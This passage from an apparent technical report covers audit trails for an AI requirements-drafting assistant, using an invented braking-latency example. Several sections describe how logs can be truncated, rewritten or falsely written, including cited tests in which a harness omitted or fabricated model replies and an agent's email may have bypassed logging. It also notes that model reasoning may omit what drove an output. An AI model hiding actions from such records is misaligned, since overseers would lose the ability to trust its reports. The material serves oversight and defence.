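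The model's reasoning text doesn't prove what caused the output, because a model generates its reasoning in the same way as its answer and may leave out what influenced the answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues that Ojewale and colleagues cite, documents such omissions. Ojewale and colleagues also point out that audit trails establish the order of events but not that one event caused another. To find out whether passage 2 produced the 150 ms, an engineer would have to change the number in that passage, rerun the inference and see whether the draft changes with it.

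### What OpenTelemetry's conventions cover

A company can take some of these field names from OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI, which define a span for each model call, search and tool execution. The requirement levels below are as of spring 2026.

| Field | Attribute name | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | `gen_ai.provider.name` | Required |
| Model requested | `gen_ai.request.model` | Required if available |
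| Model that answered | `gen_ai.response.model` | Recommended |
| Temperature | `gen_ai.request.temperature` | Recommended |
| Seed | `gen_ai.request.seed` | Required if the request includes one |
| Token counts | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | Recommended |
| Stop reason | `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` | Recommended |
| Error | `error.type` | Required if the operation failed |
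| System instructions | `gen_ai.system_instructions` | Opt-in |
| Messages to and from the model | `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages` | Opt-in |
| Tool descriptions | `gen_ai.tool.definitions` | Opt-in |
| Tool name | `gen_ai.tool.name` | Recommended |
| Tool arguments and result | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Opt-in |

As with retrieval, the software saves actual text only if someone enables it, so it is easy to overestimate what a new installation records. According to Greptime (2026), a database vendor, one line of Python starts tracing calls to OpenAI's models, but developers have to enable the capture of prompts and answers separately. Otherwise, a supplier's traces of REQ-217 would include timings and token counts but neither "revision C" nor "150 ms".

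Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, the company can put the text directly in the spans, or store it elsewhere and put a reference in each span. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for production systems with sensitive data or high volumes, and this also allows separate access rights. That suits an audit trail, though the conventions didn't yet define a common format for the references. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* also describes an optional event that can hold the inputs and outputs independently of the traces.

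Monitoring systems often keep only a sample of traces to save money. This is fine for measuring average response times, but an audit trail has to keep every trace that led to a work product. A supplier that uses one pipeline for both purposes should check that the pipeline doesn't discard spans while keeping the text they refer to.

The generative-AI conventions have no fields for a template's version, a tool's version, the permission behind a call or a human approval. They do have a field for a prompt's name, but if someone edits the template without renaming it, the old and new records look alike. The supplier has to add the missing fields itself.

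The attribute names aren't final either. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the conventions' new repository had no official release as of 21 August 2026. A company that adopts the newest definitions therefore has to cite the exact state of the repository instead of a release number. It should also keep a copy of the definitions, since the records may outlast the web page by decades.

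Several names have already changed. The count of input tokens used to be `gen_ai.usage.prompt_tokens`, and the old attribute for the prompt text no longer exists. Tracing libraries that predate the change should keep using the old names until a developer switches them, so two components of one assistant may use different names for the same attribute. A search for the new name then misses the records that use the old one, without any error message. Groves (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, lists such silent failures as a reason to take the standard seriously. A simple safeguard is to run a known request through the assistant after each update and check that every expected field is present.

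What the logging can record also depends on where the supplier installs it. Many companies route model traffic through a gateway, a server that controls access and costs. Wang, whose employer sells one, acknowledges that a gateway alone doesn't provide a complete trace, because it can't record searches and tool calls that run inside the application. For REQ-217, the gateway would record three model calls. It would record the database results only as text in the next model call, without the permission used, the duration or any sign that the software had altered them.

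### The schema of Ojewale and colleagues

OpenTelemetry's conventions come from software monitoring, whereas Ojewale and colleagues designed their schema for accountability. Every event has the same core fields: an identifier, the time, the system, the actor, the event type, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, and a space for details. Two more fields link each event to the previous one in a hash chain, and a signature is optional.

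The design has three layers. In the capture layer, small programs called emitters turn technical steps into events, and people record approvals, waivers and formal statements through a separate form. The store layer keeps all events in one append-only sequence. The use layer lets an auditor check the sequence for changes, reconstruct what happened to one model or deployment, and export the relevant part. Industries can add required fields or rules through profiles. An automotive profile could, for instance, require a review event before any generated requirement enters a baseline.

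Ojewale and colleagues also published a small library to show that the design works. Its component for running models records the path and method of each request, digests of the request and the response, the response time and, optionally, a short preview. They recommend recording metadata rather than raw text to protect privacy, and the full design lets an event point to more detailed logs with stricter access. But a team that installed only the sample library would have trouble debugging REQ-217, because it would have at most a short preview of the text.

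| Question about REQ-217 | OpenTelemetry, default settings | Sample library |
|---|---|---|
| Which model version answered? | Yes, if the provider reports it | Only the identifier that the company assigned |
| Did the output reach its length limit? | Yes | No |
| Was revision C in the input? | No | No |
| What did the database queries return? | No | No |
| Who approved the model for this use? | No | Yes, if someone recorded the approval |
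| Has anyone altered the record since? | No | Yes, through the hash chain |

As with retrieved passages, no one can recover the text from a digest. The preview wouldn't help much either, because the first lines of a 4,310-token request are probably system instructions.

A supplier could combine the two approaches by using OpenTelemetry's names for the technical fields and adding events for approvals and reviews, modelled on those of Ojewale and colleagues. Neither approach records the full text by default, which isn't enough for safety-related engineering because an engineer can't find a wrong number in a record that doesn't contain the text. The supplier can keep the full text in a protected store and put a reference and a digest in the trace.

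### Recording the options that were not taken

An engineer may also want to know what else the assistant could have done. *Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) proposes software that receives a goal, lists possible ways to achieve it, removes those that violate a policy and selects the best remaining option. The software stores the outcome as a "decision artifact", which includes the rejected options and the reasons for rejecting them.

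Chernov compared these records with admission logs from Kubernetes, a system for running software on groups of computers. An admission controller checks one proposed change at a time, accepts or rejects it, and logs the decision. Chernov posed six questions an auditor might ask and checked which ones each record alone was enough to answer.

| Question | Decision artifact | Admission log |
|---|---|---|
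| Did the system admit the request? | Yes | Yes |
| Which option served it? | Yes | No |
| What else did the system consider? | Yes | No |
| Why did it reject each alternative? | Yes | Yes |
| Was a compliant alternative available? | Yes | No |
| Can someone derive the decision again from the record? | Yes | No |

The score of six to two depends heavily on the choice of questions, which Chernov made alone. Three of the four questions that the admission log failed concern a choice among options, and an admission controller receives only one. Different questions would have exposed gaps in the decision artifact, because the prototype didn't record the parameters of the original request, the circumstances at the time or the steps of the selected plan.

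Chernov considers the last question the strongest because the test only reproduces a decision and doesn't require anyone to judge it. In all 10 cases, picking the highest-ranked option that had passed the policy check gave the recorded decision. But the test takes the ranking and the policy results from the same record, so it can show that the final choice was consistent with them, but not that the software had evaluated the policies correctly.

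Chernov's software chooses by explicit rules, so the recorded reason is the actual reason. A language model has no such rule for deciding to query a database, and a field called "reason" would only hold more text from the model. An assistant's log can, however, reliably record the model's options, especially the tools it could have called. If the model had a tool for checking document revisions and didn't use it, the supplier should look at the instructions. Without such a tool, better instructions alone wouldn't have revealed revision D.

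### The records for REQ-217

The supplier in the example stores the full text of every input and output. Some fields are the same for all three inferences in trace TR-88213. As before, the names and values are invented.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Provider | Vendor V, called directly, without a gateway |
| Model requested | v-large |
| Model that answered | v-large-2027-01-20 |
| Template | draft-requirement, version 14 |
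| Conversation history | None |
| Passages | Five, in the order of the retrieval record, none truncated |
| Tools offered | search_requirements 3.2 and find_parent 1.7, both read-only |
| Sampling | Temperature 0.2; top-p and top-k not set; seed not offered |
| Output limit | 2,000 tokens |

The remaining fields differ between the inferences.

| Field | First inference | Second inference | Third inference |
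|---|---|---|---|
| Start (UTC) | 10:42:09 | 10:42:15 | 10:42:19 |
| Added to the input | – | First query and its result | Second query and its result |
| Input tokens | 4,310 | 4,386 | 4,586 |
| Output tokens | 214, including 152 for reasoning | 203, including 146 for reasoning | 506, including 410 for reasoning |
| Stop reason | Tool call | Tool call | Finished |
| Errors and retries | None | One request refused because of a rate limit, then accepted | None |
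| Output | Request for the first query | Request for the second query | Draft of REQ-217 |

The draft reads: "The emergency braking software shall deliver the brake command to the brake controller within 150 ms of the decision to brake." The vendor's summary of the reasoning mentions the limit in the interface specification but not the specification's revision.

| Field | First database query | Second database query |
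|---|---|---|
| Tool | search_requirements 3.2 | find_parent 1.7 |
| Arguments | Current braking project; "brake command latency"; any status | Current braking project; safety goal SG-03 |
| Identity | Assistant's account, acting for engineer E-114 | Assistant's account, acting for engineer E-114 |
| Permission | Read access to the current project | Read access to the current project |
| Database state | Revision 90412 | Revision 90412 |
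| Result | No matches | FSR-031, revision 4, which has no latency limit |
| Effect on other systems | None | None |
| Duration | 0.3 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| Refusal or approval | No refusal; approval not required | No refusal; approval not required |

The token counts agree with the rest of the trace. The input grew from 4,310 to 4,386 tokens because the first inference added 62 and the query result added 14. The first inference's reasoning added nothing because, in this example, the vendor doesn't send old reasoning back to the model. A larger increase would have meant that the model received something that isn't in the log.

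"No matches" applies only to the current project, because the search arguments and the permission both excluded other projects. The second query found the right parent requirement, but that requirement contained no limit, so it did not contradict the 150 ms figure. The list of tools shows that the model could search for requirements but could not check whether a specification was still in force. The supplier would therefore do better to add that check than to look for a more capable model.

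## Linking records to requirements, reviews and releases

The records of trace TR-88213 end with a draft on the engineer's screen. They show where the model could have found the 150 ms limit, but not whether the limit reached a car. To find out, someone has to follow the draft through the review, the requirements database, the code and the vehicle's software. Safety and process standards already require traceability between most of these work products, but the link from the accepted requirement back to the assistant's trace is usually missing.

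### Identifiers from the request to the vehicle

Tracing software links the spans within a trace by recording each span's own identifier and that of its parent, the step that started it. OpenTelemetry's *Overview* describes a trace as a graph of spans connected by parent-child links. The root span, which has no parent, is the engineer's request for REQ-217. Its six children are the retrieval, the three inferences and the two database queries.

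If a step runs on another server, the assistant has to send the identifiers with the call. *Trace Context* (2021), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, defines a common format for this. The call's header contains a trace identifier of 32 hexadecimal digits, a parent identifier of 16 digits, a version number and a field for flags. The receiving server keeps the trace identifier but replaces the parent identifier with its own span's identifier before it makes further calls. "TR-88213" is a readable label that the supplier maps to the 32-digit trace identifier.

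Once the assistant has answered, other systems assign the identifiers. The ones below are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Identifier | Example | Record that should cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace and span | TR-88213, third inference | Review |
| Review | RV-5102 | Requirement version |
| Requirement and version | REQ-217, version 1 | Baseline and commit |
| Baseline | BL-31 | Supplier's software release |
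| Commit (saved change to the code) | 9f3c1d7 | Supplier's software release |
| Supplier's software release | BR-3.4 | Vehicle software version |
| Vehicle software version | VS-2029.1 | Carmaker's register of versions |

Each record links to an earlier one, because nobody should reopen a finished record to add a link. The trace was complete at 10:42, hours before the review began. A separate index can store the same links in both directions to make searching faster.

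Span identifiers alone can't link records to individual requirements, because one inference can draft ten requirements of which the reviewer accepts six. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, describe the same problem in laboratories where AI agents run experiments and draft papers. A log of spans records which calls occurred, but a reviewer wants to know which measurement supports a claim. Yin and colleagues want software to give every draft, table and important claim its own identifier. Under this approach, the supplier would give each drafted requirement its own identifier and digest.

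### Clocks, time zones and order

Sorting the records by time can put them in the wrong order, because the timestamps come from different machines. Suppose the clock of the requirements database is six seconds slow. The first query ran at 10:42:14, but the database logged it at 10:42:08, one second before the start of the inference that requested it. Someone who relied on the timestamps would think the model had the query result from the beginning.

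Synchronising every server with a common time source makes such errors much smaller but doesn't remove them, and a server can lose its connection to the time source without anyone noticing. Parent identifiers don't settle the order either, because all six steps have the same parent. The assistant should therefore number its steps. The data also indicate order. The second inference's input contains the first query's result, so the query must have come first. W3C's provenance standard relies on this kind of reasoning. As De Nies explains in *Constraints of the PROV Data Model* (2013), different systems' clocks may disagree, so the standard orders events such as the creation and use of a document and assumes as little as possible about time.

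Machine records should use Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). For human actions, it helps to store the local offset as well. A review signed in Germany at 15:05 on 9 March 2027 is signed at 14:05 UTC. Detroit is normally six hours behind Germany, but only five between 14 and 28 March that year, because American clocks go forward two weeks earlier. On 31 October, the hour from 02:00 to 03:00 occurs twice in Germany, so "02:30" without an offset is ambiguous.

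### The chain in W3C's provenance model

The trace, the review and the code repository each have their own vocabulary. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) offers a common one, with three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as revision C of a specification. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or generates entities, as an inference does. An agent is a person, an organisation or a piece of software that bears some responsibility for an activity. The chain for REQ-217 then looks like this:

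| Activity | Entities used | Entities generated | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Question; index snapshot IDX-1184, including revision C | Five passages | Assistant, for engineer E-114 |
| First two inferences and their queries | Question; five passages; requirements database | Two query results | Assistant, for engineer E-114 |
| Third inference | Question; five passages; two query results | Draft of REQ-217 | Assistant, for engineer E-114 |
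| Review RV-5102 | Draft; passage 2 | REQ-217, version 1 | Reviewer E-087 |
| Baselining | REQ-217, version 1; other requirements | Baseline BL-31 | Configuration manager |
| Coding | REQ-217, version 1 | Commit 9f3c1d7 | Software engineer E-140 |
| Supplier's build | Commit 9f3c1d7; baseline BL-31 | Release BR-3.4 | Supplier |
| Vehicle integration | Release BR-3.4; other suppliers' software | Vehicle software VS-2029.1 | Carmaker |

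To follow the chain, a reader finds an entity in the "generated" column and looks for later rows that use it. The phrase "for engineer E-114" indicates what W3C calls delegation, meaning that the assistant acted on the engineer's behalf and the engineer keeps some responsibility for the outcome.

The model also has a relation called derivation, which is easily confused with use. In W3C's example, a painter mixes a colour but never applies it to the canvas, so the painting doesn't derive from that paint even though the painter used it. Similarly, all five passages were in the input of the third inference, but the draft need not derive from all of them. Under PROV-DM, whoever makes the record decides when derivation holds.

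PROV also does not directly express whether a passage supports or contradicts a statement. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) explains that PROV covers how things were produced, while support and contradiction depend on comparing the contents of the passage and the statement. The supplier's software can automatically record that a passage was in the input. Whether the passage shaped the draft and whether it supports the text are judgements, so the record should name the person or program that made them.

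*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV with types for prompts, model calls, responses and tool runs. Souza and colleagues tried it on a workflow that imitates metal 3D printing at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A language model picks the control settings for each layer, taking its earlier decisions into account, so one mistake can affect later layers. The linked records let a user trace a faulty decision back to the sensor data and forward to those layers. The evaluation's five example queries show that the vocabulary can express such questions, but Souza and colleagues didn't measure how often the answers were complete.

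### The human decision as a record

Many requirements databases reduce a review to a status that changes from "draft" to "accepted". That loses the reasons, and often the rejected drafts too. The decision needs a record of its own:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Review | RV-5102, 9 March 2027, 14:05 UTC (15:05 local time) |
| Reviewer | E-087, who did not request the draft |
| Text reviewed | Third inference of TR-88213, digest 3d92… |
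| Decision | Accepted as REQ-217, version 1 |
| Grounds | Wording follows the guideline; limit matches passage 2; link to FSR-031 is correct |
| Sources opened | Passage 2, in the assistant's window |
| Difference from the draft | None |

The grounds and the sources are the most useful fields for someone investigating the error. They show that the reviewer checked the number only against the copy the assistant displayed and so never saw revision D.

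If a reviewer edits a draft, the record should contain both the draft and the edited version, because the percentage of text changed can be a misleading measure of an edit's importance. The draft of REQ-217 has 21 words and 126 characters. Correcting "150" to "120" changes one character, or 0.8% of the text, but it would have been the most important edit. Replacing "deliver the brake command to the brake controller" with "send the braking command to the controller" changes far more of the text and probably doesn't change the meaning. It would help if the software separately flagged changes to numbers, units and words such as "shall" and "should".

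The record of a rejection also needs to state the reason. If three reviewers reject drafts in one month because of outdated limits, the supplier has reason to check its index before another reviewer overlooks an outdated limit.

The accepted requirement should still show that a model drafted it. In *AI as Consumer and Participant*, Ji (2026) argues that every AI-assisted contribution to an engineering model should remain distinguishable from human work and count as a proposal until it passes a defined review. Without that distinction, an assistant that later retrieves REQ-217 as an example can't tell whether a person worked out the limit or another model run copied it.

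### Where the links break

The link between a log record and a requirement breaks most simply when an engineer copies a sentence from the chat window into the requirements database, because the text arrives without its trace identifier. A button that inserts the draft directly can include the identifier, but engineers will still copy and paste. Searching the logs for the sentence may recover the link later. A search by digest fails if the engineer has changed even a comma, so the software also has to search for similar text.

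Long chats cause a related problem even if the trace identifier survives. Koch (2026) points out in *Agentic Agile-V* that these chats contain superseded assumptions and that a reviewer can't easily tell which instruction governed a change. Koch's rule is to turn the conversation into a short brief, have someone review it, and let the assistant work only from the reviewed brief. The requirement can then cite the brief.

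Links also break when one assistant calls another assistant or an outside tool. According to Langfuse's *MCP Tracing*, the two sides of a Model Context Protocol (MCP) connection produce separate traces by default. MCP messages now have an agreed place for trace identifiers, but both sides have to use it. A proposal for the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents, would adopt the same convention. According to the proposal, the sender and receiver may otherwise use different field names. A server that can't parse the version in W3C's trace header should start a new trace, so a formatting mistake can split a trace in two without an error message. The header's flag indicating that the caller may have recorded trace data is only a recommendation, and the receiving server may keep nothing.

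When the supplier sends REQ-217 to the carmaker, the exchange file may have no field for the supplier's trace. Even if the file includes the trace's identifier, "TR-88213", the carmaker can't open the trace. The supplier can send the identifier with a digest of the trace and keep the contents. If the supplier hands over the trace in a later dispute, the carmaker can use the digest to check that it hasn't changed since delivery. The companies also need a table that matches their document names, because they may use different numbers for the same interface specification.

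Later edits break links in a way that is harder to notice. Suppose an engineer corrects REQ-217 to 120 ms and the database overwrites the old text. The link to TR-88213 still works, but it now leads to a draft with a different number, and the old commit appears to implement a limit that its programmer never saw. PROV avoids this by treating each version as a separate entity. Version 2 would be a revision of version 1 and would cite revision D and the change request. The old commit would still point to version 1.

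A company can also use models to propose missing links. *Trust-Aware Multi-Agent Traceability* (Essam, Wael and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for automotive software. Its data set has 535 requirements, components and tests from six subsystems, including emergency braking. One AI agent derives a software requirement from a system requirement, links the two and rates its confidence in the link from 0 to 1. A second agent later rates the same link without relying on the first rating. If the two ratings differ by more than a set amount, the system creates a conflict entry for an engineer to resolve. Every link carries a justification, a status and the name of the agent that created it.

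Those labels are worth copying, since a link that a model inferred in 2031 is much weaker evidence than one that software recorded in 2027. But the comparison would not have exposed the error in REQ-217, because both agents would probably have correctly placed REQ-217 under FSR-031 with high confidence.

### Forward and backward queries

A linked trail has to support forward searches, such as finding which work products used revision C of a document. The search starts from the document and its revision, finds every inference whose input contained a passage from that revision, and follows the resulting drafts to their reviews. Suppose it returns 14 inferences and 3 accepted requirements. The 14 inferences belong to only 6 requests, because the model ran more than once within some requests and received the same passages each time.

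| Outcome of the request | Requests | Inferences |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepted the draft | 3 | 9 |
| Reviewer rejected the draft | 1 | 2 |
| Engineer asked a question; no work product on record | 2 | 3 |

An engineer now has to read the three requirements. Only REQ-217 needs correcting, because it contains the outdated limit. The second uses a signal name that is the same in revisions C and D, and the third is about a warning light and took nothing from the passage. The query returned these two because the model had used revision C in PROV's sense, which includes material that was an input but did not affect the output.

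The query can also miss things. The engineers who asked the two questions may have pasted an answer into a test plan, so someone should ask them what they did with the answers. If an engineer read revision C directly and wrote a requirement by hand, there is no inference to trace. The query will find that requirement only if it includes the ordinary links between requirements and specifications.

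The search continues from REQ-217 to the code and the cars. Essam and colleagues define the impact of a change as everything within a chosen number of links. REQ-217 is one link from the commit, two from the supplier's release and three from the vehicle software. With a search limited to two links, the supplier would know which release to fix but not which cars have it.

To find which passages support REQ-217, an analyst searches backward from version 1 through the review and the draft to the third inference, which has five passages and two query results. The analyst must then read these to learn that only passage 2 contains a latency limit. Yin and colleagues would avoid this reading by storing the claim "150 ms" as a separate record that points to the exact value in its source. A checking program or a person then marks the claim as supported, unsupported or contradicted.

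For REQ-217, a program that only compared the numbers would have marked the claim as supported, since both are 150. The supplier therefore also needs to check whether the source is in force. Once someone finds revision D, the supplier can add an entry recording that the revision contradicts the limit. The earlier entry stays, so an assessor can see what the supplier knew in March 2027 and what it learned later.

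### Agile V and evidence for an exact version

Some researchers want software agents to produce these links during development. *Agile V* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) combines short iterations with the V-model, in which each stage of development has a matching stage of testing. One agent turns an engineer's request into requirements. A second writes the code, while a third writes tests from the requirements without seeing the code. A fourth runs the tests, and a fifth logs decisions. A person must approve the requirements before coding starts and the result before release.

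Koch and Wellbrock tested the method by building software that controls a logic analyser, an instrument that records digital signals. After two cycles, the project had about 500 lines of code, 8 requirements and 54 tests. An engineer entered six prompts per cycle. In the second cycle, the testing agent reported ten problems, six of them major. After the rework, all 54 tests passed. The agents also produced six kinds of documents, including a traceability matrix, a risk register and a log of the reasons for decisions.

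This was one small project, run by the people who invented the method. They counted the documents as a success if they were present and complete, and no outside auditor examined whether they would satisfy ISO 9001, the quality management standard the paper uses as its benchmark. The claimed saving of 10 to 50 times compares about four hours of an engineer's time per cycle with an estimate of conventional costs, not with a second team. Separating the test writer from the code doesn't help if the requirement is wrong, as in REQ-217.

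A later paper, *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026), sets stricter requirements for these links. Its Agile-V Assurance Spine is a set of rules for deciding whether evidence justifies the next step, such as merging code or loading software onto a device. Evidence counts only if it includes the digests of the exact artefact and of the rules in force at the time. If a reviewer approves REQ-217 at 150 ms and someone then changes it to 120 ms, the digest changes and the approval no longer applies, even though 120 ms is the correct value.

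The evidence must also come from a source that can establish the claim. A passing unit test can't show that an authorised person approved a release, and a second model call doesn't count as an independent organisation. If one result supports a claim and another contradicts it, the claim fails. Each decision produces a receipt listing the artefact, the evidence accepted and rejected, and the approvals. The software repeats the main checks just before the step, in case something changed after the approval.

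Evidence can also expire when something it depends on changes. In one of Koch's examples, a new circuit board moves a sensor's interrupt signal to another pin. The firmware tests that involve the pin become stale, but the approval of an unaffected software interface can remain valid. A team that doesn't know what a piece of evidence depends on has to repeat more of the checks.

These rules could have stopped REQ-217 at the review only if the supplier had listed the interface specification as a dependency and its software had checked the document management system for the current revision. Comparing digests alone would not have revealed a problem. Koch explicitly excludes incorrect requirements that have already entered the baseline. The proposal includes example code and tests of its rules, but no results from real projects.

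### Whether a named approver is enough

All these schemes end with a person's approval. Ji considers such approval in model-based systems engineering, where engineers describe a system in a shared model instead of separate documents. Ji argues that the accountability structure of existing safety frameworks is "undisturbed" because a named person makes every assertion that enters the model and every AI-assisted contribution passes a review. Safety-critical industries already accept tools with uncertified internals if qualified people verify the output. Ji adds that recording reasons at the time of a decision gives certifiers better evidence than reconstructing them later.

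Ji's example shows how much current records leave out. A requirement in the specification of SysML v2, a modelling language, says a vehicle must stop from 100 km/h within 10 metres on a poor road. That takes a deceleration of about 3.9 g, more than tyres can achieve on any surface. A language model detected the contradiction, but the engineering model contained no record of where the 10-metre figure came from or who had proposed it. The 150 ms in REQ-217 is harder to catch because it is physically possible.

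The argument shows convincingly that reviewer E-087 and the supplier must answer for REQ-217, but it is weaker on whether the review protected anyone. Ji's comparison with other tools assumes that qualified people actually verify the output, while an approval shows only that somebody approved it. In *Agentic Agile-V*, Koch warns that agents can produce plausible work faster than people can inspect it, which leaves teams with a growing backlog of poorly checked material. If an assistant raises the number of drafts from 10 to 60 a day, a reviewer with three hours a day for requirements has 3 minutes for each draft instead of 18, but the approvals look the same in the database.

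Neither Ji nor Koch measured how carefully people review an assistant's drafts, so the worry about routine approval rests on this kind of reasoning. The worry is still reason enough to limit how much a reviewer has to approve. Koch suggests matching the checks to the risk, from an optional review for a throwaway prototype to independent tests and an explicit sign-off for safety-related work. That would leave more of the three hours for drafts like REQ-217.

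A reviewer can click an "accept" button without having read the sources. Careless approval would be harder if the reviewer had to type in the revision currently in force and the system checked that entry automatically.

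## Storing records so that they stay intact, confidential and available

Once someone discovers the error in REQ-217, its records become embarrassing because they show that the assistant retrieved an outdated specification and that the reviewer checked the limit only against that copy. The supplier keeps these records itself, so a carmaker or court that reads them in 2040 will want to know whether anyone has changed them since 2027. The records also contain employees' names and a customer's specifications, which the supplier must protect and sometimes delete.

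### The hash chain

The digests in the supplier's records, which serve as fingerprints of texts, come from a hash function. With SHA-256, the usual choice, a digest is 32 bytes long whatever the length of the text, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. A hash chain uses digests to tie each record to all the earlier ones:

h(i) = SHA-256(h(i−1) joined with record i)

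The starting value, h(0), is fixed. For each new record, the logging software does the following:

1. It reads the last digest, h(i−1).
2. It writes the new record in a fixed format, so that the same record always gives the same bytes.
3. It joins the two and computes h(i).
4. It stores the record together with h(i).

To verify the chain, a program starts from h(0), recomputes every digest and compares it with the stored one. The format is fixed because two programs might otherwise write the same fields in a different order, which would change the digest even if nobody had altered the content.

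Suppose the trail has three records and someone changes the limit in the second from 150 ms to 120 ms, so that the assistant's draft looks correct. The digests below are shortened and invented.

| i | Record | Stored h(i) | Recomputed h(i) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retrieval: passage 2 comes from revision C | 7c1e… | 7c1e… |
| 2 | Draft of REQ-217: "within 150 ms", altered to "within 120 ms" | b904… | 2fd7… |
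| 3 | Review RV-5102: accepted | 51aa… | e836… |

The program reports a break at record 2. Record 3 also fails, although its text is unchanged, because the software originally computed its digest from b904…. If the person replaces b904… with 2fd7…, record 2 passes and the program reports the break at record 3 instead.

Someone who controls the store can also replace 51aa… with e836…, and then the whole chain verifies. SHA-256 needs no secret, so anyone can recompute the hashes, and an ordinary computer can do this for a chain of a million records in minutes. Deleting records from the end is even easier. If the person deletes record 3, the other two still match, and the draft appears never to have been accepted.

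Contrary to what Ojewale and colleagues write, replaying the chain isn't enough to confirm that nobody has truncated it, because a shortened chain is also valid. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited and deleted records at ten positions in a log of 10,000. Checking the chain detected the changes at nine positions but not at the last record, which has no later record to check it against.

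The end of a chain can also disappear by accident. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) set a database to confirm each write before the data was on disk, and then killed it. Over five runs, the database lost the records of seven decisions that client programs had already received, at least one in each run, and all five chains still passed verification.

### Proof that the supplier can't rewrite

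Digital signatures make it harder to recompute the chain undetected. The logging software signs each digest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Someone who rewrites the chain also needs the private key, so the key belongs on a separate signing device rather than the log server. Signatures don't reveal whether records have been deleted from the end of the chain, because the signatures on the remaining records are still valid.

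Write-once storage prevents changes and deletions until a set date. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue from the US standards institute NIST, covers the protection of audit records under the heading AU-9. The options that Open Security Architecture reproduces from it include write-once hardware, storage on a physically separate system and cryptographic protection. Write-once storage protects records only once they reach it, so if the software transfers them hourly, someone can still alter those made since the last transfer.

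An external timestamp shows that a digest existed at a certain time. The supplier sends the latest digest to a timestamp authority, which returns a signed statement of the time. The authority receives only the 32-byte digest, which reveals nothing about the brakes. *Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, uses ordinary timestamps as its baseline, with qualified ones as the goal. Under eIDAS, the EU regulation on electronic trust services, qualified timestamps carry a presumption of integrity that the other side in a dispute would have to rebut. But the supplier could delete the latest entries in its chain along with the timestamps that covered them, so somebody else should hold copies.

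A Merkle tree lets an auditor check one record without seeing the others. The software computes a digest of each record, joins the digests in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this with the results until one digest, the root, remains. A million records need 20 rounds, because 2^20 is 1,048,576.

To prove that review RV-5102 is in the tree, the supplier gives the auditor the review and an inclusion proof, made up of the 20 neighbouring digests on the path to the root. The auditor hashes the review, joins the result with the first digest, hashes the pair and repeats this with each further digest. After 20 steps, the result must equal the root. The proof is 640 bytes long (20 digests of 32 bytes each), and the other 999,999 records stay private. With a plain hash chain, the auditor would have to work through every later entry.

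The auditor also needs a root that the supplier can't replace. Placing it with an outside party is called anchoring. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare several places to anchor a root, including timestamp authorities, public append-only registers and public blockchains. They conclude that a blockchain is justified when the parties haven't agreed on anyone to trust, and that a hash chain with write-once storage is enough for internal audits. The supplier and the carmaker already have a contract, so the supplier can send the carmaker each day's root.

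An outside root also prevents the supplier from keeping two trails, one for the carmaker and one for an authority, both of which could be valid chains. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, only the version with anchored roots detected such a fork.

| Event | Chain alone | Chain with signatures, key held elsewhere | Signed chain with roots held by the carmaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits an earlier record | Detected | Detected | Detected |
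| Someone edits a record and recomputes the chain | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Someone cuts off the end | Missed | Missed | Detected if a root covers the missing records |
| The software omits a record or writes a false one | Missed | Missed | Missed |

### An intact record can be false or incomplete

The last row matters most for an assistant's audit trail, because the assistant's own software usually writes the trail. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this case with a coding assistant's harness, the program that calls tools for the model and keeps the log. They added a hash chain and then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced, and the chain verified in all 28.

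Such gaps also occur without manipulation. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends more than one, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent as released and found replies missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs. They noticed the gaps only because their test environment kept a separate log of everything that passed between the harness and the model.

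*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives a constructed example in which a firm claims that a person approves every external e-mail its agent sends. The agent's log is signed and chained, and it passes verification. But the mail gateway shows four e-mails with attachments in March, while the log contains three. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account, so the verdict for that e-mail is "undecidable".

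Zhao and colleagues call a claim auditable only if four things are fixed before anyone reads the records: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the required records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding the claim. One proven exception contradicts the claim. To support it, the auditor needs evidence that the records captured every relevant action and that each action complied with the policy. If a necessary record is missing, the result is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

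A supplier's claim that "an engineer reviews everything the assistant drafts" would be hard to check, because a draft pasted into the database has no trace identifier. A better claim would be that every requirement in baseline BL-31 passed a review under version 4 of the review procedure, by someone other than its requester, before the baseline was approved. This claim also covers pasted text, and its records come from the requirements database, which another team runs, so the assistant's software can't hide an omission. REQ-217 would fully satisfy the claim because a reviewer accepted it, but that doesn't show that the review was good.

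Zhao and colleagues also prove that signing, chaining or externally checkpointing a party's own entries cannot support such a claim if the party could have left out a violation without changing anyone else's records. They assume that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. That assumption does not cover the fabricated sentences in the tests by Dai and colleagues, so an auditor should check each of the two sets of records against the other.

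### When the software can't write a record

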